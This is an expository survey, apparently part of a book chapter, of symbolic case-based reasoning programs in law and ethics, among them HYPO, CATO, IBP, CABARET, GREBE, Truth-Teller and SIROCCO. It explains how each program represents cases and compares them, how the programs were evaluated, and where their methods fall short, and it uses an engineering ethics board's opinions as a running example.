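In HYPO, Crown's best reply to Kawneer was that Crown had told its secret to only a handful of outsiders, while the plaintiff in Midland-Ross had told 100. CATO could not have produced this reply because it gives both plaintiffs the same factor, "secrets disclosed to outsiders", which makes the cases identical on that point. Aleven acknowledged that CATO could not compare cases by the magnitude of their factors. CATO also could not raise the number of outsiders to 150 to see how the argument would change.

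The word "factor" obscures this change because two research groups used it differently. In a 2002 note on dimensions and factors, Rissland and Ashley explained that both their groups had adopted the word because it sounded more legal than "dimension". In Rissland's group at Amherst, it was still another name for a dimension, and the group's bankruptcy law program, BankXX, still recorded how far along each applicable dimension a case lay. In Ashley's group at Pittsburgh, it meant a feature with two values.

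Replacing dimensions with factors lost less information in trade secret law than one might expect. Only three of HYPO's thirteen dimensions (disclosures to outsiders, competitive advantage and security measures) took more than two values in practice. Most of the others recorded a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an agreement specifically mentioned the product.

The loss is more serious when a quantity can help either side. Bench-Capon's 1999 conference paper, *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models*, takes the example of a person who has been abroad and claims to have changed country for tax purposes. A long absence supports the claim, and a short one undermines it. The legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor had replaced the length of the absence with two factors, "long duration" and "short duration", so someone has to choose the cut-off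 between them. The law sometimes supplies one, such as the three years that British law required for "ordinary residence". Often it does not, and the whole dispute may be about where the cut-off should be, in which case a program given the label "long duration" has been given the answer.

The cut-off may also depend on the other facts. American police can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause and waiting for one would risk losing evidence or endangering the public. How urgent the search has to be depends on how much privacy the person can expect. Urgency that justifies looking at something in plain view may not justify an intimate body search, so no single cut-off for "urgent" works for every search.

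Even with an agreed cut-off, factors can put arguments in the wrong order. Suppose two people have sold their old homes and moved abroad. One has been away for 12 months and has also taken a permanent job there. The other has no permanent job but has been away for 20 months. If anything over 11 months is long, the factors supporting their claims are:

- first person: {sold home, permanent job, long duration}
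- second person: {sold home, long duration}

The first set contains everything in the second plus one more factor, so a program that compares sets will rank the first claim higher. This ranking is unjustified because the extra eight months may outweigh the job. Bench-Capon argues that an additional favourable factor is sure to strengthen a claim only if the durations are the same. He found no way to add quantities to Prakken and Sartor's method without weakening it, and he noted that HYPO also ignored magnitudes when it ranked precedents by how closely they matched.

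Later researchers were still drawn to factors because they are simple. Comparing two cases only requires comparing two lists, and most formal theories of precedent started from such lists. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, modelled CATO's style of argument before extending their account to HYPO's dimensions.

A board that uses factors still has to judge where Engineer A's building falls on a scale of danger. Two board members who disagree about how dangerous the wiring is may both tick "danger to the public", and the record then won't show their disagreement. If one of them thinks the risk is too slight to tick the factor, their yes-or-no answers will differ, but they will have no place to write down why.

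### When the details below a category still matter

After a program using a factor hierarchy has decided that an abstract factor applies, it may still need the reasons for that decision. Bench-Capon argues that this depends on how the program will use the abstract factor afterwards.

He imagines an unemployment benefit for people who are under pensionable age, have paid the required contributions, and are seeking suitable employment. Whether a job is suitable depends on many things, including the claimant's health, previous occupation and length of unemployment, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. But nothing can make up for failing one of the three main conditions. A 90-year-old will not qualify, however hard she looks for work. A 64-year-old man with the minimum contributions will qualify if his search is just good enough. (The pensionable age for men was then 65.)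 The program should therefore decide the question of suitable employment separately and pass only a yes or no to the final comparison. Otherwise, an excellent search for work might wrongly compensate for being 90.

When the abstract factor is itself weighed, the program has to keep the details, because they show how strongly the factor applies. In either arrangement, the program should not count both an abstract factor and the reasons for it in the same comparison, because that would count the same facts twice.

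The engineers' code does not settle whether a program can record danger as simply present or absent, or must also record its degree. If "paramount" means that any real danger to the public overrides a promise of confidentiality, the program needs to record only whether such a danger exists. If the board weighs danger against confidentiality, the program must use the likelihood and severity of harm in the final comparison. The three opinions fit either reading, because Case 82-2 involved no serious danger and safety prevailed in the other two.

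CATO did not combine its five issues into a verdict. Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, did so in a program called Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP. They took its top level from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law:

misappropriation of a trade secret = (valuable information AND efforts to keep it secret) AND (improper means OR use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship)

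IBP used factors and past cases to decide which side was favoured on each issue, and then applied the rule, so a plaintiff could not use strong evidence of bribery to make up for worthless information. IBP also restored some differences in strength between factors. "Knock-out" factors raised their side's chance of winning by at least 80% over the usual rate. Weak factors raised it by less than 20%, and IBP did not treat an issue as raised if only weak factors supported it. But each factor had the same strength in every case, so a minor deception still counted as much as an elaborate one.

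Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with other programs, including versions of HYPO and CATO, on 184 trade secret cases (the 148 from CATO and 36 more).

| Program | Correct, out of all cases | No prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.8% | 1 case |
| CATO version | 77% | 22 cases |
| HYPO version | 67.9% | 50 cases |

The best of the other machine learning programs reached 88%. HYPO and CATO were not designed to predict results, and the scores count every abstention as a failure. When the HYPO version made a prediction, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 88% for the CATO version. IBP's advantage came largely from answering almost every case accurately. The test could not show whether magnitudes matter, because the case records contained only factors. People had identified those factors. SMILE, a companion program meant to find the factors in the text of a case, performed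 considerably worse.

### CABARET: rules and cases in turn

IBP's designers took its top-level rule as given. When a rule comes from a statute, the parties also argue about what its words cover. Rissland and her student David Skalak built CABARET at Amherst to model such arguments about the American tax deduction for a home office. Broadly, the taxpayer must use part of the home exclusively and regularly as a principal place of business, and an employee must do so for the employer's convenience. The statute has no definition that settles what makes a place of business "principal".

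CABARET had one component that applied rules and another that compared cases by HYPO's methods. Earlier hybrid programs had mostly used cases as a fallback when rules failed, or as a check on the rules' answer. CABARET gave the components equal standing. Control rules determined the program's next step based on what either component had found so far.

Suppose a lecturer claims the deduction for a study where she writes and prepares her classes. She meets every condition except, apparently, the requirement that the study be her principal place of business, because her university also gives her an office. CABARET treats this as a near miss on the rule and can search for two kinds of cases that help her. In the first, a court accepted a home study as the principal place of business of someone with a similar job, so the term is wider than it first appeared and she meets the condition. In the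 second, a court allowed the deduction even though the condition was not met, which suggests that the condition is not strictly necessary.

The tax authority has the opposite interest. If the taxpayer's situation fits the rule's wording, the authority can look for similar taxpayers who lost anyway and argue that the rule has an unstated exception. Each decided case can therefore widen or narrow the statutory term.

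The rules also help CABARET compare cases. If the only open question is whether the study is her principal place of business, CABARET can ignore a difference in how regularly two taxpayers used their studies. Rissland and colleagues say the program implements a theory of statutory argument with three levels: strategies, the moves that carry them out, and the basic operations that make up the moves. They report no test of how good its arguments were.

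Engineer A's duty to notify an authority has the same structure, since the condition in doubt was whether his client had overruled a *professional* judgement. On this reading, the board's analogy with Case 84-5 is an argument for widening the term, because an engineer who lets a client dismiss a safety warning has "gone along" even if the warning was not based on his own expertise.

### GREBE: precedents that keep their explanations

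Karl Branting's GREBE, developed at the University of Texas, stored the reason for each decision, which HYPO had left out. In *Integrating Generalizations with Exemplar-Based Reasoning* (1989), Branting started from the premise that general knowledge alone is not enough to solve problems in many fields. GREBE therefore attached explanations to each precedent, linking particular facts of the case to the legal conclusion they justified. The system worked with Texas law on compensation for injured employees.

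An invented example shows how such explanations fit together. Suppose that an injury on a journey is covered if the employer directed the journey and the journey served the employer's business. A building worker is hurt while driving to buy ice for his crew on a very hot day, after the foreman told him to "sort something out". No precedent involves ice, but two are useful:

- A worker drove to fetch a machine part after a supervisor asked him to deal with a breakdown. The court held that the employer had directed the journey, because the supervisor had given him a task that he could not do on site.
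- A worker left a site to fetch drinking water without telling anyone. The court held that the trip served the employer's business, because the crew could not have kept working without water.

The second worker lost his claim because nobody had directed his journey. A program that compared whole cases would be unlikely to cite his case in support of a claim. GREBE's method can use just the part that explains why fetching water served the business, and combine it with the explanation of "directed" from the machine-part case. The rule connects the two parts, and each precedent links events to one of the rule's general terms.

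To match explanations to new facts, GREBE stored the relations between facts, such as "the foreman instructed the worker", and searched the precedent for a corresponding pattern. A list containing "worker", "foreman" and "ice" would not show who gave the instruction or who needed the ice. GREBE ranked the arguments it produced for and against a conclusion by an approximate measure of their strength.

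Rules also helped GREBE to find better matches. Branting and Porter (1991), in *Rules and Precedents as Complementary Warrants*, describe two ways. In case elaboration, the program infers further facts that make the new case more like a precedent. For example, it might infer from the foreman's position that he spoke for the employer. In term reformulation, when the precedents for a term match the new case weakly, the program replaces that term with others whose precedents match strongly. The ice trip may not closely resemble any precedent for an injury "in the course of employment", but good matches appear once a rule breaks that phrase down into "directed by the employer" and "served the employer's business". Branting and Porter argued that a program can benefit fully from using rules and precedents together only if it does not have to try them in a fixed order.

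GREBE's analyses could be better or worse without being simply right or wrong, so Branting had an expert in the field grade a mixture of analyses by GREBE and by law students without knowing who had written which. GREBE did as well as the students or slightly better. Branting and Porter call the evaluation preliminary, and it compares GREBE with students rather than practising lawyers. But the blind grading tested the quality of the arguments, which a count of correctly predicted winners would not measure.

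### Which links the programs store

All four programs connect events to legal categories, but the connections differ in what they contain and in how widely they apply.

| Program | What the link connects | What the link records | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | A fact to a position on a scale | Which direction helps which side | Every case with the required facts |
| CATO | A factor to an abstract factor and then to an issue | Whether the lower item counts for or against the higher one | Every case with the factor |
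| CABARET | A statutory term to decided cases | Which conditions the statute sets and how courts have applied its terms | The conditions apply generally, the applications case by case |
| GREBE | Particular facts of a precedent to an open-textured term | Why those facts justified the conclusion | That precedent, and new cases whose facts match it |

Once someone has placed deception and paying off an employee under "questionable means", CATO can use that general link to compare every dispute that involves either. A mistaken link therefore distorts all those comparisons. A faulty explanation of a precedent in GREBE misleads only people who rely on that precedent, but someone has to extract each new precedent's explanation from the court's opinion and write it out as relations.

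The explanations are perhaps the easiest of these links to obtain for a moral program. An ethics board usually publishes its reasons, and a professional code provides conditions that cases can widen or narrow. A general hierarchy of moral reasons is harder to justify, because morality has no *Restatement* to copy it from. People may agree that a client refused to repair the wiring and still disagree about whether this is a reason to break a confidence.

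A program for such disputes would have to let its users argue about the links as well as the facts. Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, developed a formal theory that allows this, with examples inspired by Dutch dismissal law. In his theory, one statement can support or attack a conclusion, and another statement can support or attack the link between them. In Engineer A's case, "he was not an electrical engineer" can attack the link from "he knew about the wiring" to "he had to report it", instead of counting directly for silence. "He knew that the defects could injure the occupants" can defend that link.

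## Comparing two moral dilemmas by their reasons: Truth-Teller

Ashley also applied the method from law to ethics. In the mid-1990s he and Bruce McLaren, a doctoral student at Pittsburgh, built Truth-Teller, a program that compared two short stories in which somebody must decide whether to tell the truth. It printed a few paragraphs on how the dilemmas were alike and how they differed, and left the decision to the reader.

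*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) starts from the work of Carson Strong, a medical ethicist who had written out casuistry as a procedure. Strong's reasoner first lists the principles and professional duties that bear on a problem, the possible actions, and the features in which problems of this type differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case in which that action would be justified. Finally, she asks which paradigm the new problem resembles most. Truth-Teller supplied the kind of comparison needed for this last step, but did not carry out the whole procedure.

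### What the program stored about a dilemma

Truth-Teller could not read the stories. A person had to describe each one as a network of actors, relationships, actions and reasons.

The actors were the truth teller, who had to decide whether to tell the truth; the truth receiver, who would hear it; and anyone else the decision would affect. The relationships between them came from a taxonomy of about 80 types. Some were specific, such as family and commercial relationships, and others were abstract, such as "high trust" and "authority". In every dilemma, the truth teller could tell the truth or withhold it, either by staying silent or by lying outright. Some dilemmas had a third option. Rick, for example, knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

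In Truth-Teller, a reason was a rationale for taking one of the actions, so a reason against speaking appeared as a reason for silence. Each reason had a record of the people who would benefit and a place in a hierarchy with four general types at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based the four types on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Like CATO's factor hierarchy, this one allowed matches at a more general level, so two reasons could match even if they had little in common on the surface.

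The program also recorded three properties of a reason. Its criticality was how serious the consequences were. A reason was altruistic if it benefited someone other than the truth teller, and principled if an ethical principle supported it. A reason could be neither, such as when someone kept quiet for money.

In one of the pairs of dilemmas that McLaren and Ashley work through, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the second dilemma, Terry, who coaches a Little League baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

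| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Truth receiver | His client | The league authority |
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to information about what he is buying; the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience; avoiding unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Fairness to the other teams under the rules; an example of honesty for the children |
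| Reasons to stay silent | Money for Victor; Victor's professional standing | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

### From reasons to a comparison

The program worked in four phases. In the first, alignment, it matched the parts of one dilemma with the parts of the other. It matched telling the truth in Victor's story with telling the truth in Terry's. The client's two rights to information had no exact counterpart, but the program matched them with Terry's duty to the other teams because all three came under the general type "fairness". Nothing in Victor's story matched the example set for children, so the program marked that reason as found only in Terry's.

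In the second phase, qualification, the program assessed how strong the reasons were. It first gave each reason a set of labels, some based on the relationships between the actors. Professional advisers owe their clients more than coaches owe opposing players, so the labels for the two fairness reasons differed.

| | Client's right to know of inexperience | Fairness under the rules of the game |
|---|---|---|
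| Duty | High | Average |
| Trust | High | Average |
| Principled | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |
| Criticality | Average | Average |

It then compared reasons across the two stories. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of these conditions holds:

- criticality(X) > criticality(Y)
- q(X) > q(Y) for at least one of the other four labels q, and q(X) < q(Y) for none of them

Like HYPO's comparison of security measures, the second condition ranks neither reason higher if each is ahead on one label. Here Victor's reason leads on duty and trust and ties on the rest, so it is stronger. (Read literally, the rule has a flaw. One reason can be stronger because its consequences are graver, while the other is also stronger because it leads on the remaining labels. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant the second condition for reasons of equal criticality.)

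In the third phase, marshalling, the program selected and ordered the material for the text, based on how comparable the dilemmas were. It treated two dilemmas as comparable if they had similar reasons on both sides, or if both had critical consequences. If they had similar reasons for only one of the actions, it made a more limited comparison. It treated them as incomparable if no reasons for the same action matched, or if the consequences were critical in one dilemma and ordinary in the other. Victor's and Terry's dilemmas had similar reasons on both sides, so the program collected the similarities first and then the arguments about which of them had the better basis for telling the truth. In the last phase, interpretation, it turned this material into English sentences.

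The resulting text began with the similarities. Both men could tell the truth for the sake of fairness and keep quiet for the sake of a benefit. The text then gave one argument that Victor had the stronger basis for telling the truth, which was the trust and duty between him and his client. It gave four arguments for Terry:

- He would set children an example of honesty.
- The benefit of his silence is probably small.
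- Principles support all his reasons for telling the truth, but not all of Victor's.
- His reasons are purely altruistic, whereas Victor also hopes to gain goodwill.

The last two arguments are odd, because Victor's client has the same right to know whether or not Victor profits from his honesty. Both arguments would disappear if nobody had entered the goodwill as a reason. Adding a reason for Victor to tell the truth therefore made the case for telling it look weaker, whereas in CATO an extra factor in the plaintiff's favour could never hurt the plaintiff. A weaker case might be the right result for a program that judges Victor's character, but the question was what he should do.

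The text also left out two reasons in the table, the future harm to the client and Sammie's distress. Only Victor has the harm as a reason to speak, and only Terry has the distress as a reason to stay silent. Both would have supported the view that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth, so the score of four arguments to one is misleading.

When McLaren and Ashley paired Victor with a third man, Josh, the program produced quite a different text. Josh meets a wanted murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The surviving ex-wife, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the murderer asks Josh where she lives. The program first stated that a life was at stake only in Josh's dilemma. It then concluded that the two dilemmas were hard to compare, and listed Victor's less serious reasons without arguing about who had the better basis for honesty.

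Setting the comparison aside is sensible when one case involves a lawyer's embarrassment and the other a threatened murder, but as a general rule it would hinder a casuist, since extreme stakes are often what make a case clear. The program might have set aside a comparison of the sound house in Case 82-2 with the dangerous building in Case 90-5, although a casuist needs both cases to judge Engineer A's situation.

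### Five ethicists grade the program

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's texts. In the first experiment, the program compared twenty randomly selected pairs of dilemmas. The researchers added two comparisons written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that the set included texts by both the program and people, but not how many of each or which were which. They graded each text from 1 to 10 on how reasonable, complete and sensitive to context it was, using the standard they would apply to short answers by undergraduates and ignoring clumsy language.

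In the second experiment, they graded five comparisons of Victor's dilemma with other dilemmas, including Terry's and Josh's. They gave one set of grades to all five comparisons together.

| Mean score out of 10 | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 comparisons | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, 5 comparisons with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

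One of the two human texts raised the human average considerably, scoring 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on each of the other two scales. Working back from the average, the other human text scored only about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher than that on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found the results encouraging and called the program "somewhat successful".

The experiment cannot show much more than that. Two human texts are too few to establish how well people do the task, and, as McLaren and Ashley point out, no person compared the same pair of dilemmas as the program. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from differences between the pairs. The graders were not complete outsiders either. The five people McLaren and Ashley thank for taking part in the evaluation include Strong, whose procedure had inspired the project, and Matthew Keefer,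 who published with Ashley the following year.

McLaren and Ashley suggest that the scores rose in the second experiment because the ethicists could see the program's task more clearly when one dilemma stayed the same. This may be right, but grading the five texts together could also have hidden a weak text.

The written criticisms are more informative than the scores. Several ethicists complained that the program treated the facts of each story as fixed and produced no "what if?" questions. Truth-Teller would have needed a more detailed record of the reasons, actions and actors to vary the facts as HYPO did. The designers considered adding factors, as in HYPO, for this purpose.

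The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One objected to the program grouping professional status and financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley thought the hierarchy might need a narrower category between the two levels, such as selfish benefits from a job. They also considered a more troubling explanation, that people thinking about ethical dilemmas look for exact matches and don't find general ones interesting.

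### Do experienced people compare cases?

In a related study, *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) gave twelve dilemmas of the same kind, about disclosing information, to fourteen high school students and six graduate students in medical ethics. They expected the more experienced graduate students to compare cases explicitly, as Strong recommends, and chose dilemmas that made it easy to draw analogies between them, but even the graduate students drew few.

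In one dilemma, a doctor believes that an elderly patient needs to stay in hospital for longer than the three days that Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, will pay for. He must decide whether to report a more serious condition than she has. One graduate student applied a rule and said he should not, because this would cheat everybody who pays for the system. Another began with the doctor's duty to provide adequate care and looked for an honest way to fulfil it, such as a hospital fund for free care or a different but correct diagnosis with longer coverage. This student would allow the false report only if everything else failed.

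Ashley and Keefer call the second approach a strategy of role-specific obligations. It accounted for 68% of the graduate students' 63 responses and 28% of the high school students' 149. Nearly 40% of the graduate responses, but only about 3% of the high school responses, used its most complex form, which includes explaining what would have to change for a different action to be right, or why another action is wrong. These results are preliminary because the researchers had not yet checked whether different raters would classify the responses the same way. Also, nine of the twelve dilemmas were about health care, where graduate students in medical ethics know more about people's roles.

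Truth-Teller's attention to professional relationships fits these results well, but its fixed list of actions fits less well, since the better answers often proposed an action that the story had not mentioned. Few answers compared cases, which also weakens the idea that a program that does so reproduces what ethical experts normally do. This is weaker evidence about whether comparing cases is useful, because the questionnaire asked only what to do and why, and the students, unlike lawyers, had no professional reason to look for similar cases. Ashley and Keefer still thought that comparing cases could teach beginners which circumstances change a professional's obligations.

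### Without parties, a claim or a decision

Truth-Teller kept much of the legal programs' method. People chose and named the relevant features, and the program compared them without numerical weights. It used general categories to match different facts, looked for differences in both directions, and, like HYPO, gave no verdict. But its dilemmas had no counterpart to three parts of a lawsuit.

Unlike legal cases, Truth-Teller's dilemmas have no pair of opposing parties. A CATO factor always favours the same party, but a general type of reason in Truth-Teller can favour either action. Avoiding harm gives Victor a reason to speak, because his client may suffer, and gives Josh a reason not to, because Judy may die. The program therefore had to record, for each dilemma, which action a reason supported and whom it would benefit. Because there was no opponent to answer an argument, a single text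 comparing two people who were not in dispute replaced HYPO's exchange of point, response and rebuttal.

A lawsuit also has a claim that limits what is relevant, as trade secret law did for HYPO. Truth-Teller's designers needed reasons that would cover both a baseball league and a murder, which helps to explain why the top types in their hierarchy are so broad. They could not simply take a more exact list from moral theory. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), a chapter on such programs, lists the lack of agreement about which ethical theory is best as one of the obstacles.

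The most important thing Truth-Teller lacked was a decision in Victor's dilemma, without which his story is, strictly speaking, not a case. HYPO could cite a court for the relevance of each feature, but Truth-Teller had only the reasons its designers chose. It also could not conclude anything about what Terry should do by comparing him with Victor. If Victor must tell his client the truth, and Terry's reasons for speaking are at least as strong as Victor's and his reasons for silence no stronger, then Terry should speak too. But the program had no answer to Victor's dilemma, and its comparison found arguments in both directions.

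The engineering opinions do have answers. Truth-Teller could have aligned Engineer A's situation with Case 90-5, since both engineers had to weigh harm to the people in a building against a client's wish for silence. It would probably have marked the immediate danger in Case 90-5 as more critical. Because the board found a duty to speak in Case 90-5, a lawyer for Engineer A could cite this difference to argue that the duty does not extend to him. McLaren used decided cases of this kind in his next program, SIROCCO, described in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003).

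## Principles defined by the cases that apply them: SIROCCO and ProEthica

By the 1990s the engineers' ethics board had published hundreds of decisions, which it justified by citing provisions of its code and its own earlier opinions. McLaren designed SIROCCO to use those citations. Given a new situation, the program suggested which provisions and past cases an engineer should consider and left the verdict to her. It relied on the idea that the board's past uses of a provision show what the provision means, even if nobody can state exactly when it applies.

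### Definition by conditions and definition by cases

An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet for a term to apply to it, while an extensional definition lists the things the term applies to. For example, one can define the prime numbers below ten by a condition (whole numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves) or by a list (2, 3, 5 and 7). Both definitions cover the same numbers, so either is adequate.

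Principles in ethics are harder to pin down. McLaren considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define them by conditions exact enough for deduction. But experts who justify a conclusion about a particular case often link a principle to particular facts, and McLaren treats these links as an extensional definition of the principle. For the engineers' duty to hold public safety paramount, such a definition might begin as follows:

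- Case 84-5: carrying on with dangerous construction work without a site representative
- Case 89-7: Engineer A's silence about the wiring and machinery
- Case 90-5: silence about structural faults that threatened tenants

Unlike the list of primes, this list is never complete. The next engineer's situation will not be on it, so a program has to determine whether that situation is similar enough to a listed one instead of looking up the answer. The boy in Hart's church faced the same problem, but the board, unlike his father, usually gives some explanation of which facts made the principle apply.

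### The board's opinions

NSPE created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give expert opinions on how the code applies to specific circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed engineers. The board has issued more than 650 opinions, which anyone can search by subject, keyword, year or provision of the code.

There were a little over 400 of these opinions when McLaren and Ashley began working with them in the 1990s. They covered gifts, plagiarism, political contributions, criticism of other engineers, exaggerated claims about a firm's staff and much else. Most of the code's 74 provisions gave only very general guidance, and some conflicted with others.

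The board's opinions are convenient for a programmer because each one sets out the facts and the ethical question, cites provisions and sometimes earlier cases, and reaches a conclusion. But engineering ethics has no model of argument as explicit as the one in trade secret law, and its problems don't end in a win for one of two parties. An engineer who discovers a hazard might tell the client, tell the authorities, resign, or do all three in turn, and the board might approve of some of these and not others.

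### How the board applies a provision

McLaren uses the term "operationalization" for the ways experts tie an abstract principle or a past case to particular facts. He took the word from Jack Mostow's 1983 research on card playing. Unlike card players, the board does not have fixed rules or a small set of possible moves.

McLaren and Ashley describe the design of SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) in a paper in *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (1999), edited by Althoff, Bergmann and Branting. Their main example is Case 92-6. Engineer B, who supervised Technician A at an environmental consulting firm, sent him to sample drums on a client's land. The technician thought from experience that the drums probably contained hazardous waste. If they did, the law specified how to transport and dispose of them, and someone would have to notify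 the authorities. When he asked what to do, Engineer B told him just to document the samples. Because the client gave the firm other work, Engineer B told the client where the drums were, described the contents as "questionable material" and suggested getting rid of them. The client hired another firm to take them away.

The board concluded that Engineer B should have been more forthright and reported the possible hazard to the client or the appropriate authorities. This opinion and the one on Engineer A show the main ways in which the board bridges the gap between its code and the facts:

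- It ties a provision to particular facts. In Case 92-6, the duty to protect the public applied to an engineer who had heard that some drums might be hazardous and then gave the client a vague account of them.
- It ranks one provision above another for the facts at hand. In Case 92-6, Engineer B's obligations to the public overrode his obligations to the client. McLaren and Ashley call this technique "Define Code Superiority".
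- It ties a past case to new facts, or explains why the case does not fit them. The board did both in Engineer A's case, when it drew its analogy with Case 84-5 and set Case 82-2 aside.

SIROCCO recorded links of the first sort in what its designers called Code Instantiations. A Code Instantiation connects a provision to the conduct in question, to the other facts that were critical, and to the order in which these happened. One for Case 92-6 might read:

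*hold public safety paramount* ← Technician A tells Engineer B that the samples may be hazardous, **then** Engineer B does not tell the client

GREBE had used stored explanations in a similar way within a single area of law, whereas SIROCCO had to cover all of an engineer's professional life.

### A case as a chronology

Truth-Teller had represented each dilemma by the reasons on either side, and McLaren and Ashley came to think this left out too much. They wanted SIROCCO's users to be able to record what happened and when, because the order of events can decide whether someone has done wrong. An engineer who certifies a building and only later learns of a defect has made a mistake, but one who already knew of the defect has deceived somebody. None of the earlier legal programs they reviewed let users specify the order of events.

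The person entering a case wrote it in a restricted form of English, the Ethics Transcription Language. Its vocabulary had 190 types of action and event, 70 types of actor and object, and 11 expressions of time. Each fact consisted of a verb phrase and up to three arguments, and an argument could itself be a fact. The statement that the technician told Engineer B about his suspicion therefore has this structure:

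informs(Technician A, Engineer B, believes(Technician A, may be hazardous(samples)))

McLaren and Ashley's chronology of Case 92-6 has fourteen facts. These are the ones on which the verdict depends:

| No. | Fact | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technician A collects samples from the client's site | During his employment under Engineer B |
| 6 | Technician A believes that the samples may be hazardous | After 5 |
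| 9 | Technician A informs Engineer B of this belief | After 6 |
| 10 | Engineer B instructs Technician A to record that the samples exist | After 9 |
| 11 | Engineer B gives the client limited information about the site (*questioned*) | After 10 |
| 12 | Engineer B does not inform the client of the technician's belief (*questioned*) | As part of 11 |

The label "questioned" marked the conduct that the board had to judge. The action types formed a hierarchy. For example, "employs" and "hires the services of" both came under a more general type for working as a professional engineer. A second hierarchy grouped the provisions of the code. The paramount duty was one of eight provisions under "Duty to the Public".

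At least six people around the United States added 35 cases through a website, which offered a tutorial, definitions of each term and 47 transcribed cases as models. The website was meant largely to make them transcribe cases in similar ways. McLaren and Ashley had noticed that GREBE's matching could fail when two users described similar events differently, and they did not expect guidance to remove the problem. Users still had to decide which facts were relevant, whether to add facts that the opinion only implied, where to divide a sentence, and which near-synonym to choose.

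The example shows that transcribing a case can change its facts. The board wrote that the technician knew what the law would require *if* the drums held hazardous waste. In Fact 8 of the chronology, he knows that somebody should inform the authorities about the hazard or potential hazard, which is a stronger claim and makes Engineer B's conduct look worse.

Fact 12 raises a more general difficulty because it records something that did not happen. There were many people Engineer B did not tell about the drums, but the chronology mentions only the client. A transcriber who records this omission already suspects that Engineer B should have told the client. If she is working from a published opinion, the board's statement of the question can point her to the omission. An engineer describing her own situation has to notice it herself, and if she does not, SIROCCO cannot match it to similar omissions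 in its case base.

### Retrieval by counting

SIROCCO looked for relevant cases in two stages. The first was quick and crude. For every case the program kept a count of how often each type of action or event occurred. To compare two cases, it multiplied their counts for each type and added up the results. If nₖ(x) is the number of times that type k occurs in case x, the score is

score(x, y) = Σₖ nₖ(x) · nₖ(y)

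McLaren and Ashley work this out for Case 92-6 and Case 89-7, which is the opinion on Engineer A.

| Type of fact | Count in 92-6 | Count in 89-7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs someone that | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hires the services of | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Knows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Instructs someone to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provides limited information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **10** |

This score ranked Engineer A's case fourth among the 63 that the program could have retrieved. The ranking is sensible, since both engineers knew of a danger and said too little about it. But the score reflects this resemblance only loosely. One of the two "informs" in Case 92-6 is Fact 12, in which Engineer B does *not* inform the client, so the program counted telling and failing to tell as the same kind of event. The danger added nothing to the score, because the program counted only the outermost verb in each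 fact. "May be hazardous to safety" occurs in both chronologies, but in Case 92-6 it is part of another fact (the technician *knows* that the site may be hazardous).

These faults are tolerable in a first stage, which passed about ten candidates to a slower and more careful comparison. The second stage could discard an irrelevant case but could not recover a relevant one that the first had missed. Long chronologies are a more serious problem because they contain more facts to match. Case 77-11 had seventeen, and the program retrieved none of the cases it should have at the benchmark setting that McLaren and Ashley examined most closely.

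### Comparing the order of events

The second stage compared structure. The program tried to pair the actors, objects and facts of the new case with those of each candidate, taking into account the order of events. Code Instantiations focused this search on the few facts that had mattered to the board, so the program did not have to search for a match to a routine hiring as thoroughly as for a match to a concealed hazard.

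This kind of comparison can detect a difference between Engineer A and Engineer B that counting cannot. Both chronologies contain someone who informs, someone who knows and someone who gives limited information, but the information travels in opposite directions. Engineer A learned of the defects from his client and failed to report them to the authorities, whereas Engineer B learned of the hazard from his own technician and withheld it from the client.

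After matching, SIROCCO was designed to use the board's links to suggest what might bear on the new problem. Suppose Case 92-6 were new and the program had matched it with Engineer A's. The board had tied Engineer A's silence to the duty to protect the public, so the program might suggest that duty, the confidentiality provision the board weighed against it, and the earlier cases the board discussed. The user would then have a short reading list and some indication of why each item was on it. In 1999 this last step existed only as a design, and the second stage was under construction. McLaren and Ashley tested the first stage on its own.

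### Testing SIROCCO

A test of retrieval needs an independent measure of which cases are relevant to each other. McLaren and Ashley found none for engineering ethics, so they built one from the board's citations. Two opinions counted as similar if they cited the same provisions or if one cited the other.

For provisions, let P be the share of the first case's provisions that the second case also cites, and R the share of the second case's provisions that the first also cites. The two combine as

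provision overlap = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula penalises a missing provision more than a superfluous one. Provisions that were merely close together in the code hierarchy earned partial credit. For cases, the measure was 1 divided by the number of citations on the shortest path between the two opinions. A direct citation therefore scored 1, two opinions that both cited a third scored ½, and unconnected opinions scored 0. The benchmark gave provisions twice the weight of cases:

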